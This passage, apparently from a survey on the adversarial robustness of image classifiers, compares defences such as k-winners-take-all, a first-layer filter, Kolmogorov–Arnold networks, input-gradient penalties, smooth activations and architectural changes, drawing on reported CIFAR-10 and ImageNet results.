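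Athalye and colleagues recovered usable gradients by approximating the non-differentiable step with a smooth one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took this as a reason to study differentiable networks even when the defences of interest are not differentiable.

The k-winners-take-all activation shows how a new component can fail in this way. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020) replaced the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third output from 0.49 to 0.51, the second drops to zero and the third jumps from zero to 0.51. The network's output therefore has many small jumps, which Xiao and colleagues intended to make the gradient useless to an attacker. They reported higher robust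 accuracy under gradient-based attacks, with and without adversarial training.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks against k-winners-take-all and twelve other published defences, and circumvented all thirteen. An attack that allowed for the jumps in k-winners-take-all removed most of its claimed robustness. Most of the original papers had already included attacks adapted to their own defence, so a designer's own adaptive test is not a reliable check either.

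### A filter in the first layer

In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) redesign only the first layer. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels, increased their number from 16 to 256, and added max pooling over 5 × 5 blocks. Larger filters can average over more pixels, and measurements show that the new layer weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. They trained the network on unmodified pictures and tested it with AutoAttack at 1/255.

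| Network and data | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, with filter | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 83.1% | 12.4% | 55.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 80.4% | 43.8% | 60.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 42.2% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 69.7% | 61.0% | 24.1% | 28.1% |

AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, so these results are more credible than the early claims. But in most of the tests, the filtered networks did slightly better under 40 steps of PGD than under a single step, which can be a sign of gradient masking. The differences are about one point or less and may only be due to an unsuitable step size for PGD.

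Suresh and colleagues describe the filter as competitive with adversarial training, but they compare it with a weak baseline, an adversarially trained ResNet-20 with 70.3% clean accuracy and 36.5% under AutoAttack at 1/255. In Grabinski and colleagues' experiments, a larger network with ordinary downsampling and early-stopped, one-step adversarial training reached 73.0% at the same budget, with 82.9% clean accuracy. With FrequencyLowCut pooling, it reached 80.6%. The filter's 55.1%, at almost the same clean accuracy, is modest by comparison.

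On ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues found that the filter alone gave no protection. When they combined it with one-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.0%, compared with 1.1% for the same training without the filter. The network trained without the filter had 42.4% accuracy under the one-step attack, so it seems to have suffered catastrophic overfitting. The filter may have prevented this much as FrequencyLowCut pooling does.

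All the results for the filter come from its designers. Their table also includes FrequencyLowCut pooling, which scores 8.5% under AutoAttack on ResNet-20 after standard training, compared with 12.4% for the unmodified network. This agrees with the mixed results that FrequencyLowCut pooling's own designers found.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, replace the most basic component of all. An ordinary neuron applies a fixed activation function to a weighted sum. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for every connection and adds up their outputs:

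$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i).$$

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. The theorem is about what such networks can express and doesn't imply that they are stable.

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, August 2026) compared three image classifiers built with KAN layers. Each was trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, first in the standard way and then with three defences. The adversarial training mixed clean pictures with pictures attacked by ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Interval bound propagation trains on computed limits to how far any small change to a picture can shift the output. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, averaged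 over five runs.

| Design and data | Standard training | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers, CIFAR-10 | 7.6% | 41.4% | 25.4% | 9.1% |
| KANICE, CIFAR-10 | 6.3% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 11.8% |
| PoolKANNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 54.6% | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| KAN-Mixers, SVHN | 24.9% | 68.9% | 56.2% | 33.0% |
| KANICE, SVHN | 37.9% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 31.2% |
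| PoolKANNeXt, SVHN | 11.9% | 63.0% | 43.3% | 29.2% |

The new component gave little protection by itself on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training was the best defence in five of the six rows and trailed smoothing by half a point in the other. That half-point lead is doubtful, because Meymani and Razavi-Far generated the attacks on the smoothed classifiers from the underlying network without the vote, which probably overstates smoothing's robustness. After adversarial training, the designs differed by up to 17 points on CIFAR-10, but they trained for 200, 50 and 30 passes through the data at different learning rates, so the differences may not come from the layers.

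The results under Carlini and Wagner's attack contradict this ranking. On SVHN, all three designs did better with standard training than with adversarial training, and KAN-Mixers kept 72.1% accuracy with no defence. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the listed settings don't limit the size of that change. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so such a high score suggests that the search failed, because of either masked gradients or unsuitable settings. Meymani and Razavi-Far did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack that could distinguish between these causes.

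The benchmark contains no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether KAN layers are better or worse than the usual ones. Earlier studies that Meymani and Razavi-Far review reached different conclusions. Ostanin and colleagues (2024) found that a KAN lost more accuracy than a conventional fully connected network under one-step and multi-step gradient attacks on MNIST. Alter and colleagues (2024), who used six datasets and also tested the gradient-free Square Attack, found convolutional KANs generally more robust than convolutional networks of similar size.

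## How far does penalising input gradients go?

Adversarial training has given more robustness than most of the new layers described so far, but it is slow. Each attack step needs an extra forward and backward pass for every training picture, so training against three-step PGD takes about four times as long as standard training. A gradient penalty is a faster form of regularisation that adds the size of the input gradient at the clean picture to the training loss, so training needs no attack. For very small perturbation budgets, the two methods are nearly equivalent. Researchers long believed that the penalty gave much less robustness than adversarial training at larger budgets, but an experiment from 2024 suggests that much of this gap came from using the penalty with ReLUs.

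### Why the penalty should match adversarial training

Suppose we train on equal parts clean and attacked pictures. To first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where g is the input gradient and ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. The training loss for one picture is then

$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12\bigl(L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_q\bigr) \;=\; L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_q .$$

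This is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. Training only on adversarial images, as Mądry and colleagues do, doubles the weight to ε.

The match also holds for the weight updates. Adversarial training finds the change δ, then holds it fixed while adjusting the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, each entry of δ is ε times the sign of the matching entry of g. With these signs fixed, the loss rises by ε times the sum of sign(gᵢ)gᵢ, which has the same derivative with respect to the weights as ε‖g‖₁.

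Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this equivalence on CIFAR-10 by comparing gradient penalties with adversarial training. At equal strength, a penalty and the matching adversarial training produced almost the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability. Even seven-step PGD training gave no better combination of accuracy and vulnerability than the penalties. The choice of norm hardly mattered, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient stayed nearly proportional across the networks. However, the test attacks were only about a sixth of the usual size of 8/255, and a first-order approximation should work well for such small attacks.

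### From double backpropagation to finite differences

The penalty is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1991 because they expected that making a network less sensitive to small input changes would make it more accurate on new data. They called their method double backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute derivatives, working backwards from the loss. One pass gives the input gradient, and a second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez later proposed the same penalty, using the squared ℓ2 norm, as a defence against adversarial examples.

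The results of such work were mixed. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, note that no gradient penalty had yet competed with multi-step adversarial training, and they derive a condition that helps explain why. Let m(x) be the lead of the true class, its score minus the highest other score. No change within the budget ε can alter a correct answer if

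$$m(x) \;>\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_q + \omega(\varepsilon),$$

where ω(ε) is the largest error that the first-order approximation can make within the budget. For example, if the lead is 2, the gradient norm is 40 and ε is 8/255, the gradient term is about 1.25. The picture is then safe as long as ω(ε) is below 0.75.

Ordinary training widens the lead and the penalty shrinks the gradient, but an exact penalty does not directly control ω. For a smooth function, ω grows with the square of ε, so raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 makes the gradient term 8 times as large and the bound on the error 64 times as large. A penalty on the slope at the picture can therefore protect well against tiny changes and poorly against larger ones. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so adversarial training also responds to slopes further from the picture.

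Finlay and Oberman also wanted to avoid double backpropagation, which was too slow for large networks. They estimate the gradient by taking a short step of length h in the steepest direction d and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\|\nabla L(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{L(x+h\,d)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

They treat d as fixed when they update the weights, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. The picture x + hd is in effect weakly attacked, so the method is closely related to one-step adversarial training. The estimate also penalises some curvature, because the loss can bend between x and x + hd. But the step is short, with h = 0.01, while a full ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

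They trained ReLU networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, penalising the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is suited to defending against ℓ∞ attacks. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other methods, one of them gradient-free, and counted the most successful attack on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
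|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better than the gradient penalty, but at 8/255 the strong penalty trails by 12.7 points. Part of that gap reflects the penalty's higher clean accuracy. Adversarial training at 2/255 is the fairer comparison. It beats the strong penalty on clean accuracy and at both attack budgets, but takes twice as long.

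The ImageNet experiments did not include an adversarially trained baseline, so they don't show how penalising input gradients compares with adversarial training. Penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient increased training time from 20 to 34 hours. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the true class was among the network's top five predictions for only 4.1% of images.

### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

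Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to exact double backpropagation on a more modern network. They used Swin-B, an attention-based network that compares parts of the picture within small windows. Starting from weights that someone had already trained on clean pictures, they trained it on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the loss

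$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 , \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},$$

where σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of the pixel values. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty has a weight of 1.5ε. This is three times the weight that the first-order argument gives for an equal mixture of clean and attacked pictures.

Their baseline was adversarial training with three steps of PGD at 4/255, using a recipe that then held the record for ℓ∞ robustness on ImageNet. They tested all the networks with AutoAttack.

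| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty reached 51.58% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, but used about 63% of the compute and gave slightly higher clean accuracy. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The gap between the two methods was only 0.4 points at 1/255 and 1.2 points at 2/255, although adversarial training at those smaller budgets might have widened it. At larger budgets up to 32/255, the gap stayed below 10 points under 100 steps of PGD.

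There is good evidence that this robustness is real, although small gradients have often been a sign of gradient masking. One safeguard is that AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors also doubled the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks, which fooled the network on only 0.02% more of the pictures. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on those made on the penalised network itself. If its gradients were masked, we might expect the reverse.

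The remaining gap seems to come from how the networks behave away from the clean pictures. At the test pictures, the two robust networks had almost identical gradients and almost identical curvature relative to the gradient. The average gradient length was 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after standard training. However, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network as the input moved towards an adversarial example. Finlay and Oberman's condition would lead us to expect this weakness, since the penalty acts only at the clean pictures.

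Adding the penalty on attacked images closed the gap. After one more epoch of this training, the adversarially trained network reached 56.5%, slightly above its original result. But this method requires an attack again, so it no longer saves time.

Adversarial training also did better in a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 42.1% accuracy under AutoAttack against 39.6% for the gradient penalty. The penalised network had much higher clean accuracy, 77.7% against 69.8%. The adversarial baseline is weak, though, since TRADES reached 46.9% with a network of similar size in Grabinski and colleagues' experiments.

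The more recent *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports the same dependence on budget for a method that takes no derivatives with respect to the input. The method uses a small set of sensitive directions, seven in an example with 784 input dimensions. Removing these seven directions from adversarial changes eliminated about two thirds of the changes' effect, while removing seven random directions had almost no effect. The method needs less computation than three-step adversarial training. It is designed for small ℓ2 budgets, and multi-step adversarial training is substantially better at large ones.

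Rodríguez-Muñoz's group also tried constraining the gradient's direction but not its size. In robust networks the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in fragile ones it tends to be largest in flat regions. They trained Swin-B so that the gradient of a class score resembled an edge map of the image. It reached 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 76.8% clean accuracy. Similar objectives failed, including one where the gradient's absolute values matched the edges but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. The group suggests that designing a network to depend on edges may be easier than designing one with small gradients. If so, a result from regularisation could guide the design of new layers, but they did not build such a network.

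### Why ReLUs defeat a strong penalty

Swin-B differs from the networks in earlier studies in many ways, so its success alone doesn't explain their failure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors suspected the activation function. Swin uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SiLU, another smooth variant, multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

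To test their suspicion, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. This ruined its accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs on clean images, and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training. The batch normalisation layers used their stored statistics throughout, so that changes in those statistics would not affect the comparison. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

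| Activation | Clean accuracy, penalty | AutoAttack, penalty | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but by only 1 point under adversarial training. With GELU, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, the same fraction as on Swin-B. Attention therefore does not seem necessary for the penalty to work.

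The gradient penalty can miss a nearby bend in a ReLU. Suppose a unit computes a·ReLU(x − t), which is flat up to t and then rises with slope a. If x = 0 and t = 0.01, the slope at x is zero, so the penalty is zero too. But an attacker who can move x by 0.03 passes the bend and raises the output by 0.02a. Small changes to a or t leave the penalty at zero, so the penalty does nothing to flatten the slope or move the bend further away.

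If we replace the ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10, a version of softplus, the slope at x = 0 is already 0.475a and changes gradually as t changes. The penalty can then act on the bend before the picture reaches it. Adversarial training doesn't need a smooth function for this, because an attack can move the picture past the bend, where the loss depends on the slope.

A deep ReLU network consists of very many flat pieces joined at such bends. For a given picture, the input gradients of the class scores depend only on the weights along the active routes. Training uses the penalty's derivative to change those weights, but the derivative doesn't account for which units the change will switch on or off. Each switch makes the input gradient jump. Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors argue that, because the penalty is not differentiable where units switch, gradient descent is not guaranteed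 to reduce it.

The penalty could fail because the network has small input gradients at the clean images but large ones nearby, or because training doesn't find a good solution. The first failure should leave clean accuracy high and robustness low. The ReLU network's clean accuracy instead collapsed to 17%, which suggests that optimisation failed.

The experiment used one penalty strength and one training recipe, so it does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLUs. Simon-Gabriel's group also used ReLUs in its CIFAR-10 networks, and the penalty matched adversarial training at very small budgets. Finlay and Oberman obtained moderate robustness with ReLUs at 8/255. The difficulty seems to arise with the strong penalties needed for larger budgets. Even smooth networks collapsed under a strong penalty unless training started with a very low learning rate and used an adaptive optimiser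 such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight.

A regulariser's success can therefore depend on a building block. Seeing this requires varying both the activation and the training method. Testing the penalty only on ReLU networks would suggest that it hardly works, and comparing activations only under the penalty would suggest that smoothness adds 23 points in general. A change of training can make ordinary networks much more robust, as the regularisation side argues, but this particular change needed a different activation. GELU and SiLU were already in common use, so researchers did not have to invent a new component.

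### Smooth activations under adversarial training

Smoothness can also help adversarial training, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%, without extra computation.

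They argued that the jump in the ReLU's derivative gives poor gradients to both the attack and the weight updates. To test this, they kept ReLUs in the network but computed some of the derivatives during training as if the activation were softplus.

| Derivatives computed with softplus | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Those used by the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
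| Those used for weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so the gain of 3.9 points comes entirely from training. Using softplus in the network itself as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, so about two thirds of the benefit of softplus did not require changing the finished architecture.

Smooth activations differ from the ReLU in other ways, such as giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. Xie and colleagues ruled out this explanation with a smooth function that is exactly zero for negative inputs and still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, whose derivative is continuous only when its parameter is 1. Raising the parameter to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, but by only 0.5 points in a version of ELU that stays smooth.

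The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. At 8/255 under AutoAttack, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively, so the problem was in fitting the training data. Xie and colleagues suspected that the training settings did not suit these activations.

Even on ImageNet, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Xie and colleagues' 9.3-point gain from SiLU is much larger than the 1.8 points that Rodríguez-Muñoz's group found in the same architecture under adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz's group used a three-step training attack and a different optimiser, and tested with AutoAttack. The number of attack steps probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because adding a second step improved Xie and colleagues' ReLU network by only 0.6 points. Some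 of their larger gain may come from a weaker test, since they did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet.

### The role of weight decay

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) investigated when smooth activations help. They noted that earlier evidence came mostly from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one set of training settings, and cited *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* for the observation that an activation's performance may depend on weight decay. They compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU in residual networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, after choosing the best of three weight-decay values for each activation.

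The benefit of a smooth activation depends on the rest of the training recipe. Smooth activations worked well only when weight decay did not apply to the scale and offset of the batch normalisation layers. Even with that change, ReLU outperformed them in most cases under the basic recipe of 100 epochs of TRADES. SiLU did better under a longer recipe of 400 epochs that also averaged the weights during training.

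The shape of the activations suggests why weight decay on the batch normalisation scale does harm. Halving the input of a ReLU halves its output, so the scale of the input does not change the function's shape. But SiLU is nearly a straight line close to zero. It turns 0.1 into about 0.052 and −0.1 into about −0.048, where a ReLU gives 0.1 and 0. When weight decay shrinks the scale of the preceding batch normalisation layer, more of the inputs fall in this region, and the network loses some of its ability to compute anything beyond a weighted sum.

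Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, treat the sharpness of the bend as something to tune. They measure it by the activation's largest second derivative and vary it with a parameter α. In the family that contains SiLU,

$$s_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

the largest second derivative is α/2. Ordinary SiLU has α = 1 and a value of 0.5, while the function approaches the ReLU as α grows. They trained two residual designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. In every comparison, robust accuracy was highest for values between 4 and 10. Three families of activation gave nearly the same curve up to about 15, which suggests that the sharpness of the bend matters more than the exact formula. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences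 along the curve may be noise.

The favoured range lies between the gentle bends of SiLU and GELU and the sharp corner of ReLU. This may help explain why SiLU and GELU often lost to ReLU under Huang and colleagues' basic recipe, though not why SiLU won under the longer one. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline on either side of the range to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which was lowest inside the range. Other researchers have linked lower curvature of this kind to robustness that carries over better to new images.

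Weight decay also affects how sharply these activations bend in practice, because the functions in the family are rescaled copies of each other:

$$s_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,s_1(\alpha x).$$

When a batch normalisation layer comes directly before the activation, a network with ordinary SiLU can match one with any other α by multiplying that layer's scale and offset by α and dividing the weights that follow by α. Changing α therefore leaves what the network can compute unchanged, but it affects where training starts and how strongly weight decay opposes a sharper bend. If this accounts for much of the effect that Yu and colleagues measured, the best value of α should shift when weight decay on the normalisation layers changes.

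## How much does architecture matter when adversarial training is held fixed?

Besides the activation function, engineers choose how many layers a network has, how wide they are, how quickly they shrink the picture, and whether they use convolution or attention. Several groups have varied these choices while keeping the method of adversarial training the same. A better arrangement of an ordinary convolutional network adds roughly one to four points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to nine on ImageNet. Nearly all the useful changes use parts that already existed.

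### Taking capacity out of the last stage

Most research on adversarial training with CIFAR-10 uses wide residual networks. These have three stages, each made of residual blocks (short runs of convolutions with a skip connection around them). Each stage after the first halves the width and height of the feature maps and normally doubles the number of channels. The standard version, WRN-34-10, has five blocks per stage, and the 10 multiplies the number of channels.

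Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained 125 versions of this network that differed only in depth, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. They trained each one against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with twenty-step PGD at the same budget. Larger networks were not reliably more robust, and some with about 20 million parameters beat others with more than 80 million. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and less than half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Its robust accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 51.4% for the standard network, at almost the same clean accuracy.

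All of the five best networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the last stage had the same effect:

| Channel multiplier in the last stage | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (standard) | 46.2 | 87.1% | 52.0% |
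| 8 | 33.8 | 87.2% | 52.6% |
| 6 | 24.1 | 86.8% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 17.1 | 87.0% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 86.8% | 54.0% |

The third and last stage can lose only so much capacity. Removing it entirely made the network about two points less robust than the standard one, and cutting its depth and width together brought no gain.

The standard network had 51.4% robust accuracy in the depth experiment and 52.0% in the width experiment. Repeated runs seem to differ by at least half a point, so small differences among the best networks mean little. The gains of more than two points are probably real, especially since they appeared in both experiments.

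Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain the result with the Lipschitz constant. They prove that in a network with random weights, where layer j has $h_j$ units and its weights have standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j .$$

Deeper networks have more factors. Wider layers make each factor larger only if σ stays the same as width increases, and engineers normally choose smaller starting weights for wider layers. With the usual variance of 2/h, a layer with h inputs and h outputs contributes 2√h × √(2/h), or about 2.8, whatever its width. The bound also doesn't distinguish the last stage from the others.

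They measured each network's sensitivity by attacking test images and dividing the change in the network's scores by the change in the image. Shrinking the last stage lowered this ratio and made predictions more stable. Narrowing the second stage also lowered it but did not make the network more robust. Lower sensitivity is therefore not enough for robustness, probably because the network also needs capacity in its early stages to fit the attacked training images.

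They then built a larger network on the same pattern, WRN-34-R, with channel multipliers of 20, 20 and 8. They compared it with WRN-34-12, an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.5% with TRADES and from 49.2% to 50.0% with plain adversarial training. With 500,000 extra training images, the gain was 0.6 points.

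However, WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image, twice as many as WRN-34-12, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. Moving channels from the last stage to the first two can add computation without changing the number of parameters, because a convolution applies the same weights at every position of a feature map, and the maps in the first stage have 16 times as many positions as those in the last. Extra computation can't explain the gains from shrinking the last stage alone, because those networks have fewer parameters and need less computation.

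### Redesigning the block

Shihua Huang and colleagues, a separate group, found that smooth activations work only with the right weight decay. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks and matched computation when comparing designs. Their basic recipe was 100 epochs of TRADES at 8/255.

They first changed the block. A basic block has two 3 × 3 convolutions. In a bottleneck block, one layer reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution works on the reduced set, and a third layer restores the original number. Grouped convolutions split the channels into sets and process each separately. Hierarchical convolutions also pass the output of one set on to the next. A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole picture and uses the averages to set how strongly each channel is passed on. The table shows the results of adding these features one at a time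 to a very large network, which had 262 to 270 million parameters and needed about 39 billion operations per picture in every version.

| Block | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| Bottleneck | 85.5% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| With grouped convolutions | 85.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| With hierarchical convolutions | 86.3% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
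| With modified squeeze-and-excitation | 86.6% | 60.5% | 57.8% |

In this ablation, one of the best controlled in the debate, robust accuracy rose by more than three points under both attacks. Clean accuracy also rose, and training was the same, with almost the same size and computation. The advice depends on network size, though, because the basic block was more robust than the plain bottleneck in small networks.

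They also tried 343 ways of distributing depth across the three stages and 512 ways of distributing width. Again, the best networks had less capacity in the last stage, with half as many blocks there on average as in each of the other stages. At a fixed amount of computation, robustness improved as networks became deeper and narrower, until the ratio of total blocks to total channel multipliers reached about 7 to 3. Beyond that ratio, robustness dropped quickly.

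The RobustResNet family combines the new block with these proportions. The table compares two RobustResNets with ordinary wide residual networks that need about the same computation. The stronger training recipe runs for 400 epochs, averages the weights over time and pastes pieces of some training images into others. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Networks compared | Parameters (millions) | Basic recipe | Stronger recipe |
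|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 51.7% | 57.5% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 56.3% | 61.1% |

The new architecture helps less when the training is better. Its advantage shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.0 for the large networks and from 2.8 to 1.9 for the small ones. Better training seems to provide some of the same benefit as the new architecture. But this comparison is less tightly controlled, because the figures for the ordinary networks with better training come from another group's paper, and small differences in training could affect a gap of one point.

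### Single changes on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are so small that a network hardly needs to downsample them, so results on them may not carry over to ordinary photographs. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, starting from ResNet-50 and keeping most of them close to its 26 million parameters. To reduce computation, it used adversarial training with a one-step attack for about 15 epochs. The table shows the effect of single architectural changes under ten-step PGD at 4/255, on the full validation set of 50,000 images.

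| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 58.2% | 34.1% |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in the four stages instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| Downsampling in the first block instead of max pooling | 57.1% | 33.1% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.8% | 32.6% |
| 96 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | 57.3% | 32.1% |
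| No normalisation after the first convolution in each block | 56.2% | 31.6% |
| Convolutions with gaps between the pixels they read | 53.0% | 28.4% |

Making blocks widen in the middle instead of narrowing reduced robustness, as did using fewer activation layers in each block. Enlarging the filters to 7 × 7 pixels raised robust accuracy considerably, to 34.7%, but it also tripled the number of parameters to 76 million, so the gain may have come from the added parameters alone. Peng and colleagues later compared networks of similar size and found that extra depth or width worked better than larger filters.

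The gains from single changes are not additive. Peng and colleagues combined the useful changes into RobArch-S, reducing the width where necessary to keep the network's size constant. It reached 39.9% robust accuracy, 9.5 points more than ResNet-50, whereas the separate gains add up to almost 16 points. Three layer-width settings each looked promising, but together they gave 31.0%, less than any of them gave alone.

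Peng and colleagues also retrained RobArch-S with full multi-step adversarial training, using the same settings as an earlier ResNet-50, and tested both models with AutoAttack at 4/255. RobArch-S had 44.1% robust accuracy, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy was 6.3 points higher. The overall gain is therefore not an artefact of the short training or the weak attack. Some of it comes from the activation function rather than the arrangement of convolutions, since switching to SiLU accounted for 2.9 of the 9.5 points when they added the changes one by one.

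Much of the same team condensed this advice into a few general rules in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and tested them on more networks. On ImageNet, the rules raised AutoAttack accuracy from 39.8% to 46.3% for ResNet-101 and from 42.0% to 48.9% for a wide residual network. On CIFAR-10, the rules raised accuracy from 65.0% to 66.3% for WRN-70-16, which the team trained partly on synthetic images. The gain on CIFAR-100 was also about one point.

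The smaller gains on the CIFAR datasets have at least two plausible causes. Networks for these datasets begin with a single 3 × 3 convolution at full resolution, so there is little early downsampling to make gentler. The generated images also made the baseline much stronger, and Shihua Huang and colleagues found that architecture helps less when the training recipe is good.

### Where the advice conflicts

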